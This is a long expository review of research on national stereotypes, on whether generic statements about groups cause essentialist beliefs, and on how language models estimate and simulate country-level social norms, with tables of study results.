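Country-level statements often come from people's beliefs about a nation, and those beliefs can be wrong even when nations differ. Antonio Terracciano and colleagues (2005) tested this for personality in "National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures". They asked 3,989 people to describe the typical member of their own culture, then compared the descriptions with average scores from questionnaires in which people rated their own personality or that of someone they knew.

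People in the same culture gave similar descriptions of its typical member, but the descriptions did not match the measured averages. Americans described the typical American as assertive and Canadians described the typical Canadian as submissive, although their average scores for assertiveness were almost identical. Terracciano and colleagues concluded that beliefs about national character are unfounded stereotypes that may help maintain a national identity.

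Critics replied that the questionnaires might be at fault. A German who says he is not especially punctual may be comparing himself with other Germans, an example of the reference-group effect. In 2008, Steven Heine and colleagues compared several national measures of conscientiousness with outside indicators, such as the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal clerks. The indicators correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, including ratings that Terracciano and colleagues had collected, but not with people's descriptions of themselves or their acquaintances.

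The two sides used some of the same ratings but disagreed about what to check them against. Questionnaires are vulnerable to the reference-group effect, but clock accuracy and postal speed are doubtful measures of personality because they also depend on wealth and public administration. People may also infer a nation's character from how well its trains and post offices work, in which case the correlation would show only that they had noticed this. In 2013, Robert McCrae and colleagues defended the questionnaires and reported new data from 26 cultures, in which stereotypes were again only weakly related to measured personality.

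A 2015 review by Lee Jussim and colleagues, who argue that psychologists have exaggerated the inaccuracy of stereotypes, found that beliefs about differences between demographic groups, such as men and women, often correlate well with measured differences. But even they described the evidence on national character as mixed, so their general case for accuracy gives little support to statements about whole countries.

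People can also misjudge what their neighbours think and act on the mistake. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) asked young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The great majority privately agreed, but most underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

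A norm record based on what these men believed about other men would have exaggerated the opposition to women's work, while one based only on their private opinions would have missed the expected disapproval that kept some of them from signing up. Asking both questions in a survey can reveal the mismatch, and recording both answers would alert users that the norm might change quickly once people learn what others think.

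## Whether the wording of a norm makes people essentialise

A survey might find that 30% of Egyptian hosts would mind an empty plate, and a guidebook could still report this as "Egyptians leave food on the plate." Some psychologists and philosophers argue that such sentences, called generics, do harm whatever the figures behind them, because they lead people to essentialise a group, or believe that its members have a fixed inner nature. If they are right, a norm dataset full of generics could spread this belief even if every record were accurate, and rewording the records would be worthwhile.

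### Why generics came under suspicion

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising. People generalise quickly from a few cases. For example, they avoid tigers without knowing what percentage of tigers eat people. On her account, generics express these quick generalisations, while "most" and "some" require more thought.

A generic can also suggest why a group has a trait. In an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, "women are submissive" conveys that women are submissive by nature rather than because of how others treat them. A listener can pick up this idea without anyone stating it, which makes it hard to challenge.

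Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, apply the argument to nationality as well as race, religion and economic status. They note that different societies have essentialised different groups at different times, and conclude that people learn these beliefs from one another. They consider generics an important way of passing the beliefs on. Leslie has therefore proposed that people use fewer labels and generics when talking about racial, ethnic and religious groups. She and her co-authors regard some generics about people, such as "doctors wear scrubs", as harmless.

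### The Zarpie experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Cultural transmission of social essentialism* (Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, 2012), in which adults and young children read a picture book about a fictional people called "Zarpies". The Zarpies varied in race, age and sex so that readers could not match them to a familiar group. The text came in three versions.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
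| Generic | Zarpies sleep in tall trees |
| Individual with a label | This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees |
| Individual without a label | This one sleeps in tall trees |

The participants then answered questions about Zarpies, including one about a child born to a Zarpie but raised by an adoptive mother who isn't one. The essentialist answer was that the child would take after the birth mother, because this implies that birth matters more than upbringing.

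Participants who had read the generics gave more essentialist answers than those who had read about individuals. Compared with the version without a label, the odds of an essentialist answer were 6.07 times as high for adults and 2.21 times as high for four-year-olds. The odds are the share of essentialist answers divided by the share of other answers. If 20% of answers were essentialist without a label, these increases would bring the share to about 60% for adults and 36% for four-year-olds. The effect on adults was large, at least for a group they had only just heard of.

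In another study, Rhodes and colleagues led some parents to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms, then listened to them discuss Zarpies with their children. These parents used more than twice as many generics as parents without this prompting. On this evidence, parents who essentialise a group use more generics about it, and children who hear those generics come to essentialise it too, although these two steps were tested in separate studies.

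A later result counts against the first half. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review of the field by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reports that April Bailey and Joshua Knobe gave people biological descriptions of invented groups in 2023 and found that this did not make them more willing to endorse generics about those groups. Both findings may still be right, because endorsing a sentence is different from choosing it in conversation.

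In 2021, Rachel Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes published a larger study of 204 children aged four and a half to eight, whom they tested online, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Generics strengthened the children's beliefs that a group's traits have causes inside its members and that people can't easily move in or out of the group. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a favourable result afterwards.

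Generics about real categories also appear to correlate with essentialism. Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Children whose parents used more generics about gender held more essentialist and stereotyped views of it, even when the generics were neutral or contradicted a stereotype ("Girls are good at soccer too!"). This is a correlation, and parents who use generics may also pass on their views of gender through toys, clothes and chores. Still, it gives dataset builders a reason to be wary of countering an unflattering generic about a nation with a flattering one.

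### "This one" or "most"

Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, objects that experiments like the one on Zarpies compared a generic, "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", with a sentence about one individual. The two sentences differ in grammar, but also in how many Zarpies they seem to cover. "Most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" also covers many, and it might make people essentialise just as much. If so, the harm would come from the generalisation rather than the generic form.

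Saul (2017) also argues in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* that any mention of a group can suggest that membership matters. A shopkeeper told her that many Asian men are abusive to women, and that a friend of a friend was Asian and abused his wife. The first statement has a quantifier and the second is about one man, so neither is a generic. Both suggested to Saul that being Asian had something to do with the abuse, because otherwise the shopkeeper had no reason to mention that the men were Asian. Saying that people with tonsils are violent would be just as odd unless tonsils were linked to violence.

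The argument applies to norm records because a record with "Egypt" in its country field implies that Egypt makes a difference to the rule about the plate, however carefully the builder words the rest. Saul allows an exception for social scientists who report several groups' results to find out whether the groups differ. A table with figures for Egypt, Libya and Greece would be closer to this exception than a page about Egyptians.

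Saul's other objection is summed up in an earlier title of her paper, "Generics don't Essentialise People; People Essentialise People!" Leslie's historical examples include massacres and discrimination that followed a few reported crimes, and she explains them by the mind's tendency to generalise from shocking incidents. Saul replies that if people do this on hearing of a single incident, they have already generalised by the time anyone utters a generic, so avoiding generics would do little to stop them.

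In *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing*, Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) tested the comparison that Saul had asked for. They told 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults about Zarpies using generics, sentences with "most", "many" or "some", or sentences about "this" Zarpie. They measured generalising and essentialising separately. Participants generalised if they expected a new Zarpie to sleep in tall trees like the others, and essentialised if they expected a Zarpie child who grew up elsewhere to do so anyway.

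Generics, "most" and "many" all led adults, and to a lesser extent children, to generalise. "Most" and "many" led adults to generalise more than generics did. None of the three increased essentialising. Sentences about "this" Zarpie did not lead to less essentialising than sentences with "some". A second study, with 100 children and 112 adults, again found no increase in essentialising from generics, or from pictures of many Zarpies with the same trait.

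Samples of this size would probably have revealed an effect on adults as large as the one Rhodes and colleagues reported, but they could have missed a smaller one. The two teams also scored essentialism differently, so the newer result is not a simple failure to replicate the older one. It still weakens the case for singling out generics. These results suggest that a builder who changes "Egyptians leave food" to "most Egyptians leave food" would gain nothing in either respect.

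### A real kind without an inner essence

The psychologists Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil offer one explanation for the mixed results. They distinguish between treating a group as a *kind*, whose members reliably have things in common, and *essentialising* it, which means also believing that nature causes those similarities. Chess players are a kind in this sense, because knowing that someone plays chess supports many good guesses about them. But people don't believe that chess players inherit their knowledge of the rules.

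In 2019, they gave adults either generics about an invented group, the Vawns, or sentences about individual Vawns. One set of questions measured whether people saw Vawns as a kind, for example by asking whether a fact about one Vawn is probably true of others. Another measured essentialism, for example by asking whether something internal or microscopic causes the way Vawns look and behave. According to Neufeld and colleagues, generics had a large effect on answers to the first set and a small effect on answers to the second. In further experiments, adults inferred an essence from generics about biology, such as men growing beards, but not reliably from generics about culture, such as Jews believing that eating pork is wrong.

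*There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020) repeated the contrast with 240 American children aged four to nine. Each child heard 16 generics about a group called Vawnsies. Half the children heard biological generics, such as that Vawnsies have freckles on their feet, and the other half heard cultural ones, such as that Vawnsies spin in circles when the sun goes down. The children then heard about a baby born to a Vawnsie woman but raised by an American woman, and said whether it would have the Vawnsie traits.

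| Age | Biological traits: baby will have them | Cultural traits: baby will have them |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 38% for both kinds of trait together | 38% for both kinds of trait together |
| Six or seven | 69% | 23% |
| All children | 65% | 27% |

In both groups, most children accepted that a Vawnsie had a trait "because" he or she was a Vawnsie (91% for biological traits and 84% for cultural ones). They therefore treated Vawnsies as a kind whether the traits were biological or cultural, but by the age of six they usually thought the cultural traits were learned. Even the youngest children, who didn't distinguish the two sorts of trait, tended to attribute them to upbringing.

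For the question about the baby, the study had no comparison group of children who heard only about individual Vawnsies, so 27% might still be higher than it would have been without generics. But Noyes and Keil also point out that, in the earlier research, Rhodes and colleagues mixed biological and cultural traits in one book and combined questions about kinds with questions about essences in one score. A high score could therefore mean that readers saw Zarpies as a real group without thinking that Zarpies are born that way.

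Most norm records describe behaviour, so they are more like the sentence about spinning at sunset than the one about freckles. Readers will probably assume that Egyptians learn to leave food on the plate. Records that describe temperament are more worrying, because readers could take "Germans are punctual" as a fact about upbringing or about character, and neither experiment tested such sentences.

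It isn't reassuring either that generics only mark a kind. One of the 2019 questions for measuring this was whether all Vawns are "basically the same" underneath their differences, and Neufeld and colleagues note that other researchers would count agreement as a sign of essentialism. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as essentialism. That hardly matters to critics such as Abu-Lughod, who object to portraying a people as uniform. A reader who concludes that Egyptians are all much alike has made the mistake these critics complain of, even if the reader attributes the similarity entirely to upbringing.

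### When readers learn the cause

A generic leaves open why the pattern exists. Girls may play with dolls because of something in girls, or because toy shops put the dolls in the girls' section. Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues call the second kind of explanation *structural*, because it refers to the position people occupy rather than what they are like. They tested whether people who know something about the circumstances read generics this way.

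In their 2018 study, children and adults learned that a group of children played a made-up ball game. Some participants received background information that pointed to the players' own characteristics, and others received information that pointed to the players' surroundings. Adults and children of five and six readily gave structural explanations when the background suggested one. Without such a cue, most people explained the game by the players' own characteristics, though older participants did so less often. Vasilyeva and Tania Lombrozo found the same in 2020 with adults who read about a fictional immigrant group. Another study that year found that structural information also reduced essentialist expectations about the group among children aged three to eight.

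These results can be reconciled with those of Noyes and Keil, whose participants thought of upbringing without any cue, because the studies asked different questions. Noyes and Keil asked whether a trait is inherited, while Vasilyeva and colleagues asked whether the cause is in the person or in the situation. An internal cause need not be inborn: if somebody says that Egyptians leave food because they are considerate, the cause is inside the Egyptians, but they may well have learned to be considerate. A reader can therefore recognise that a trait is learned and still wrongly attribute the behaviour to the person rather than the situation.

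For a norm, this second error is more likely, and it misses what makes the rule a norm. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because of what they believe others do and expect, which is a structural explanation. For example, a guest might leave some rice because the host would otherwise wonder whether there was enough, but clear the plate at home that evening. A record that mentions the host's concern gives readers a cause outside the guest's character.

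The value in NormAd's record about the plate, respect for the host's effort, gives a reason, but readers could easily take it as a description of what Egyptians are like. The experiments suggest that it matters where a reason places the cause, so some reasons may not help. "Egyptians leave food because they are a generous people" places the cause in the people themselves and could be worse than giving no reason.

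### How many people a generic seems to cover

Leslie and others also think that generics lead people to overestimate how common a trait is. Neufeld and colleagues describe an influential 2010 experiment by Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman about invented animals called lorches. Some participants learned what percentage of lorches have purple feathers (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) and judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. Others read the sentence and estimated the percentage.

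| Sentence | Average percentage at which people accepted it | Average percentage people inferred from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lorches have purple feathers | 69% | 96% |
| Most lorches have purple feathers | 77% | 78% |

If this gap applies to norms, a writer could accept "Egyptians leave food" because a modest majority do, and readers would then believe that nearly all Egyptians do. A reader who repeats the claim does not pass on the original figure. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) extended the test from animals to social groups and, according to Neufeld and colleagues, found the gap there as well.

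Kevin Reuter, Eleonore Neufeld and Guillermo Del Pinal, two of whom also wrote the review, argue that the method hid a similar gap for "most". The method averages all the percentages at which someone accepts a sentence, which doesn't show the lowest percentage they would accept. A participant who accepts "most lorches" at 70% and 90% but rejects it at 50% gets an average of 80%, even though they might have accepted it at 55%. "At least one lorch has purple feathers" is true at all five percentages, so it would get an average of 50%, even though one lorch is enough to make it true.

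In 2023, Reuter and colleagues instead let people mark the lowest acceptable percentage on a continuous scale. With this method, all the inexact expressions they tested had a gap, including "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". Similarly, in ordinary conversation, a cook who asks for "some lemons" expects more than one, although one or two might strictly satisfy the request.

A gap does harm only if people choose sentences that leave others with the wrong number. In a 2024 study, Reuter and colleagues found that cooperative speakers mostly avoid this by picking the wording whose implied percentage is closest to the one they want to convey. If 52% of lorches have blue feathers, a helpful speaker would say "about half", though "most" is technically true. Speakers whose goals conflicted with their listeners' did exploit the gap.

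This is more reassuring for conversation than for datasets. The program that assembled CANDLE had no percentages to match its wording to, so a reader who assumes that someone chose the words carefully will infer too much.

Leslie also suggested that people accept generics about dangerous or shocking traits on very little evidence and then apply them to the whole group. Experiments only partly support her. Shocking content makes people readier to accept generics about animals and objects, but Arber Tasimi and colleagues found no such effect for groups of people. Dimitra Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues introduced children to puppets called glippets. The children were less willing to assume that a new glippet loved playing with fire than that it loved playing with toys, and adults answered similarly. Collections such as CultureBank favour behaviour that surprised somebody, and readers may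 be similarly cautious about applying it to everyone. This is only a guess, because surprising behaviour need not be dangerous.

### Invented peoples and real nations

Nearly all of these experiments use invented groups and seldom test national norms. None of the studies described here tested whether "Egyptians leave food on the plate" makes readers essentialise Egyptians. The fictional immigrants in Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's study come closest to a nationality, and gender is the only real category among the main examples.

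Researchers use invented groups because, if participants already have opinions about Egyptians, an experimenter can't easily tell what one sentence added. But results for Zarpies could overstate or understate the effect of a real norm record. Participants know nothing else about Zarpies, so a few sentences may strongly affect their view, whereas a reader with Egyptian colleagues has other information. But a sentence about a real nation can also reinforce beliefs that people already hold. Neufeld and colleagues cite studies by Cimpian and co-workers in which generics about familiar groups led to essentialising when they matched what participants already knew. On that evidence, "Germans are punctual" would carry more risk than a generic about when Germans open presents.

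The participants also differ from the people who use norm records. Many were young children, who may have less experience with social explanations. Participants read or heard a few sentences in one sitting, while a developer may work with thousands of records and a chatbot's user may see just one. The studies of children mostly took place in the United States and Britain, and Neufeld and colleagues agree with calls to test other languages and cultures.

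### Rewording the record about the plate

Dataset builders can still use this research to judge which changes are likely to help. The simplest change is to add a hedge, as in "many Egyptians leave food" or "Egyptians usually leave food". Hedges make a record more accurate by allowing for exceptions, but there is little reason to think they prevent essentialism. Adults in the study by Hoicka and colleagues generalised from "many" and "most", and readers infer more from "usually" than the word strictly implies.

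Readers may also forget a hedge. Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues asked people to memorise facts about "all" or "many" members of one invented animal kind and generic facts about another. As they predicted, people misremembered the quantified facts as generics, especially facts that usually apply to a whole kind, such as what an animal eats. Other researchers have argued that people don't do this with every quantified sentence. If they did, they would hear that some women are good at maths and conclude that women are good at maths, which doesn't commonly happen.

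Reminding people of an exception may work better than a hedge. In a 2011 study by Leslie and colleagues, adults accepted 51% of false statements like "all ducks lay eggs". When they first answered questions about exceptions, such as whether male ducks lay eggs, they accepted only 19%. A record could therefore mention that some Egyptian hosts urge guests to finish everything, if that is true. The experiment tested whether people judge "all" correctly, so it is uncertain whether mentioning an exception would also weaken essentialist beliefs.

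Two of the studies of children support talking about individuals instead. *Speaking of Kinds* (2022) describes experiments with 497 children aged four to seven, in which an adult's generic was corrected by narrowing it to one individual. The children then relied less on the group to explain what its members are like. Benitez and colleagues similarly suggest talking about a particular girl who is great at soccer. This advice is useful for parents, but a visitor to Cairo learns little from the habits of one host. Hoicka and colleagues also found no advantage for sentences about individuals over sentences with "some".

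Percentages should do more to correct readers' estimates of how many people a norm applies to. If a record states that 30% of hosts would mind an empty plate, readers don't have to estimate the share from the word "Egyptians", and they can see that most hosts wouldn't mind. The gaps that Reuter and colleagues measured concern inexact words. But a percentage doesn't give a cause, so a reader can accept the 30% and still believe that those hosts are touchy by nature, or that being Egyptian explains their reaction.

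For this, the record needs to give a cause, and the experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues are the best evidence that giving one helps. A builder could write, "In a survey of Egyptian hosts, 30% would mind if a guest finished everything, mostly because they would worry that they had served too little." Both the figure and the reason are invented, and a real record would need evidence for them. Interviewers would have to ask hosts why they mind. A builder who guesses may give a plausible but false explanation, as the clinicians did when they blamed Mexican culture for a bus driver's missed appointments.

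### Mentioning a generalisation and promoting it

A sentence can contain a generic without endorsing it. In 2024, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues released GeniL, a dataset of more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Each sentence names a group and an attribute. Annotators marked whether the sentence generalises about the group and, if so, whether it promotes the generalisation or only mentions it.

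| Label | Example for the Egyptian plate |
|---|---|
| No generalisation | My Egyptian neighbour left some rice on her plate |
| Mentions a generalisation | Guidebooks claim that Egyptians always leave food |
| Promotes a generalisation | She's Egyptian, so of course she'll leave food |

Davani and colleagues found that most sentences that mention both a group and an attribute are not generalisations. A filter that deletes every sentence containing both "Egyptians" and "leave food" would therefore remove mostly harmless text, along with criticism of the stereotype. Their classifiers, which used the whole sentence, were only moderately accurate and worked better in some languages than others.

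The labels describe how a sentence uses a generalisation, not what readers come to believe. Mentioning a stereotype can still make it more familiar, and Saul's argument implies that it can also suggest a link between the group and the trait. The GeniL labels also don't show whether a generalisation is true. A plain norm record such as "Egyptians leave a little food on the plate" asserts a generalisation, so it would be labelled as promoting one, even if a good survey supported it.

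The distinction between mentioning a generalisation and promoting it is most useful to people who mine text for norms. Suppose someone posts, "Everyone says Egyptians leave food, but in my family you finish your plate." A program that looks for generic clauses could extract "Egyptians leave food" and count the post as support, although the writer was disputing it. If the program first checked whether the sentence mentions or promotes the generalisation, it could record the post as a disagreement, along with the family's own rule.

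## What language models do with country-level norms

Recent tests give mixed results on whether language models portray nations as more different than they are, partly because researchers have measured three different errors. A model can exaggerate the differences between countries, shrink them, or leave out disagreement inside a country. Critics of country labels might expect exaggeration from a model trained on statements such as "Egyptians leave food on the plate."

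### Too different, too similar or too unanimous

Suppose people in two countries rate phone calls on trains from 1 to 10. The average ratings are 5 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each country. The table shows how a model's simulated answers could be wrong.

| Answers | Averages | Standard deviation inside each country | Country's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.0 and 6.0 | 2.5 | 4% |
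| Differences exaggerated | 4.0 and 7.0 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Differences shrunk | 5.3 and 5.7 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Disagreement erased | 5.0 and 6.0 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Differences shrunk and disagreement erased | 5.3 and 5.7 | 0.2 | 50% |

In the last row, the model estimates the gap at 40% of its real size and wrongly has nearly everyone in a country give the same answer. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the model makes the countries too similar, while one who looked only at the share of variance, which rises from 4% to 50%, would conclude that it makes nationality too important.

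If a model erases all disagreement within each of two countries on a yes-or-no question, it must also get the difference between them wrong, unless the real populations are unanimous. The model either gives everyone in both countries the same answer, which removes the difference, or gives the two countries opposite answers, which makes the difference as large as possible.

### Estimates for 90 societies

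Eriksson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of models on everyday norms, using the Global Study of Everyday Norms as their benchmark. They asked each model to estimate the average rating people from a named society would give each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. They tested GPT-5 first, then registered two predictions before testing three newer models.

One prediction was compression, meaning that models would underestimate the differences between societies that surveys measure. For each combination, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimates were as spread out as the survey results. They also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, which shows whether a model can distinguish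 more accepting societies from stricter ones.

| Model | Ratio of spreads | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Chance variation in the survey samples explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios of estimated to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Avoidance of extreme numbers doesn't explain it either, because within a society the models spread their ratings of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation 33% to 58% more widely than the survey participants did. These ratings correlated with the survey at 0.83 or higher, so the models are good at predicting which behaviour suits which situation, even though they are poor at predicting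 how societies differ.

The weak correlations affect how to interpret the compression. A forecaster who knows little about a country should stay close to the world average, so some shrinking is sensible. If k is the ratio of spreads and r the correlation, the model's squared error, compared with giving every society the world average, is

relative error = 1 + k² − 2rk

For a combination with k = 0.47 and r = 0.25, the relative error is 0.99, so the model's estimates are hardly better than ignoring the country. Stretching them to the full spread (k = 1) would raise the error to 1.5. A developer therefore can't correct compression by amplifying national differences, because many of those differences would be wrong.

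The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate when a larger share of the participants who raised a concern about a behaviour called it vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about differences involving vulgarity. This fits Zhou and colleagues' argument that text about culture mainly covers what people remark on. Guidebook writers, for example, may warn couples about kissing in public but are unlikely to mention newspapers. The pattern is provisional because it is based on only 15 behaviours.

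Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia was a cleaner test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain the differences between them. Eriksson and colleagues measured how much of the surveyed difference each model reproduced, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic ones. A model that relied on a general idea of Arab countries would produce scores like these. However, the comparison used at most 30 combinations and omitted kissing, the behaviour on which GPT-5 did best.

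In a test of 16 societies, prompting in local languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread. But in a smaller test of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the added differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models.

The models also had trouble with change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate present norms and those of twenty years earlier, and compared the estimates with two surveys covering 120 combinations. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of combinations. Someone who guessed that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini did better. Asking a model for the norms of a particular date therefore does not reliably produce them, which matters for the complaint that norm statements present a people as timeless.

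### What compression says about stereotyping

These results count against the claim that models generally exaggerate national differences when asked for averages, but they don't show that the models avoid stereotypes. A stereotype can put countries in the wrong order without overstating the gap between them, and an average ratio below 1 can include a few behaviours for which the models exaggerated the differences. Treating Algerians and Saudis as interchangeable would also be a stereotype about Arabs, and compressing the differences between countries makes it worse. Because the models gave one average for each society, the study doesn't test whether they can represent disagreement among Algerians.

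When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave default answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's defaults were slightly closer to its estimates for Australia, at an average distance of 0.16 points compared with 0.17 for the United States. But the defaults weren't especially close to what Americans said in the survey, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. A user who names no country therefore gets answers close to the model's estimates of American norms, which may differ from the norms Americans report.

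The human benchmark also has weaknesses, since the samples were not nationally representative and students made up 70% of a society's participants on average. Asking GPT-5 about university students raised its correlation with students' answers only from 0.28 to 0.30, so a mismatch between students and the general public probably doesn't explain the poor results. On three questions about values, the survey's national averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. These correlations are reasonable support for the benchmark, but representative data on the norms themselves would be better.

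### When models play the respondents

Exaggeration appears more often when researchers ask a model to answer as a person from a country than when they ask it to estimate that country's average. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four openly available models simulate 300 people per country. The simulated people answered six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three.

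Chae and colleagues measured how far each simulated country's mix of answers was from the average mix for all the countries, then divided that by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones.

| Description of the simulated person | Differences between countries, compared with real people |
|---|---|
| An average person from the country | 184–501% |
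| A short character sketch with a country added | 44–99% |
| A detailed profile, including job, religion and personality | 14–59% |

The same models exaggerated national differences with one prompt and shrank them with another. The design of the detailed profiles may explain part of the shrinking. Chae and colleagues drew religion, politics and other attributes from the same fixed list for every country, so the simulated Indians and Australians had a similar mix of beliefs.

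The exaggeration may come partly from erasing disagreement within each country. Suppose 300 average Kenyans all say they are very proud of their nationality, and 300 average Germans all say they are quite proud. The averages are only one step apart on a four-point scale, but no Kenyan gives the same answer as any German. The measure would show a very large difference, although the main error might be that everyone in each country agrees. The measure also ignores direction, so two countries could swap places without changing the score.

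A developer who checks only overall accuracy can easily miss these errors. When Chae and colleagues gave every country in the real World Values Survey data the same mix of answers, they removed all national differences but introduced an error only about 9% as large as the models' typical error. The detailed profiles, which shrank differences most, also did best on most of the usual accuracy measures.

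Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much of the variance in survey answers group membership explains. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer 16 World Values Survey questions as people with a given country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. When the models gave a single answer, group membership explained significantly more variance than it did among real people in 22 to 31 of 32 comparisons, depending on the model. The median increase was between 3 and 14 percentage points.

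Chen and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, but the share also rises when disagreement within a country disappears. Small samples may have raised the share. They simulated about 90 respondents per question, whereas they took the human figures from the full survey, which covers 63 countries. A country with only one or two simulated respondents has little or no disagreement to measure.

Their test of individual predictions avoids this problem. A lookup table of how people with similar characteristics usually answer was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25%. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, states a similar conclusion in its title. A chatbot advising someone about a particular Egyptian host may do worse with a model's idea of a typical Egyptian than with a table of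 survey answers.

Dividing a country into subgroups won't necessarily reduce stereotyping. In American data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variance in the models' answers. A model's answers can depend too heavily on a label such as "conservative" or "over 60", just as they can on "Egyptian".

### Film plots and hidden stereotypes

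The wording of a task can also determine whether stereotypes appear. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, gave GPT-4o Wikipedia's plot summaries of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Both the model and people from the four countries wrote short rules suggested by each plot, such as that it is immoral to carry on an affair while married. Other people from the same country then rated the rules.

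The raters considered the model's rules about as accurate as the ones people wrote, although people did slightly better for China. The model's rules were more generic and less stereotyped. These two results are related, because raters were more likely to find a rule stereotyped if they found it specific to a culture (a correlation of 0.46). A model can avoid many stereotypes by sticking to rules that almost everyone accepts, but such rules tell a traveller little.

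The rules written by people may also have been unusually stereotyped. Most of the writers lived in English-speaking countries, and before writing they looked at pictures of flags, festivals and similar things meant to activate their original cultural identity. Someone who has just seen a national flag may well write a more conventionally national rule than they otherwise would.

Liu and colleagues then asked the model to rate the accuracy of various rules as if it were someone from each country. This time it gave stereotyped answers. It predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors should not live alone, but Iranian raters were divided. It predicted that Chinese people would disagree that it is bad to work all the time, but Chinese raters moderately agreed. It correctly predicted that Indians would agree with a rule praising marriage within one's own religion, although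 the Indian raters also considered the rule highly stereotyped.

The examples come from a set of 338 rules chosen for being stereotyped or for contradicting a stereotype, so they show that stereotypes can return, but not how often. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and the newer studies described here don't repeat the comparison between writing rules and predicting agreement. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that newer models can still rely too heavily on group membership when predicting answers. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) tests six models for stereotypes, but its English study concerns gender. Its comparisons between countries use different Reddit posts for each country, so they can't separate the effect of the country from that of the topic or wording.

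### Measuring consensus

Studies that compare national averages can't show whether a model represents disagreement within a country. Cultural consensus theory, which Brumann recommended for checking whether a cultural cluster exists, starts from individual answers instead. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to models in five steps.

1. Put the answers in a table, with one row per respondent and one column per question.
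2. Correlate every respondent's answers with everyone else's to get a table of agreement between pairs.
3. Calculate how much of this agreement a single shared pattern can explain.
4. Give each respondent a "competence" score for how closely they follow that pattern.
5. Estimate the group's answer to each question, giving more weight to respondents with higher competence.

The third step uses eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern accounts for. For four respondents, the eigenvalues add up to 4.

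| Correlations among four people | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Share explained by the first pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 for every pair | 3.7 | 0.1 | 92.5% |
| 0.8 within two camps of two, 0 between them | 1.8 | 1.8 | 45% |

Researchers often treat a first eigenvalue more than three times the second as evidence of one shared culture. The first two groups pass this test easily, but the third fails because each camp within it has its own pattern.

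For the fifth step, suppose three people with competence scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 answer a question with 4, 4 and 1. The ordinary average is 3, but the weighted average is (4 + 3.2 + 0.2)/2 = 3.7, which rounds to 4. "Competence" here means agreement with the majority pattern, so an Egyptian who accurately reports the customs of a small sect would get a low score.

Pothugunta and Lalor used World Values Survey answers from 10 countries on 12 topics. They ran ten models with six prompts each and treated the 60 sets of answers as 60 respondents per country. They then compared the models with people by how often the two groups' consensus answers matched and by how much more of the agreement among the models the first pattern explained. The table gives averages for five countries with high ethnic diversity, followed by five with low diversity.

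| Topic | Matching consensus answers | Share explained, models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80%, 88% | +23, +12 points |
| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +17, +18 points |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +20, +15 points |
| Economic values | 28%, 32% | +14, +8 points |
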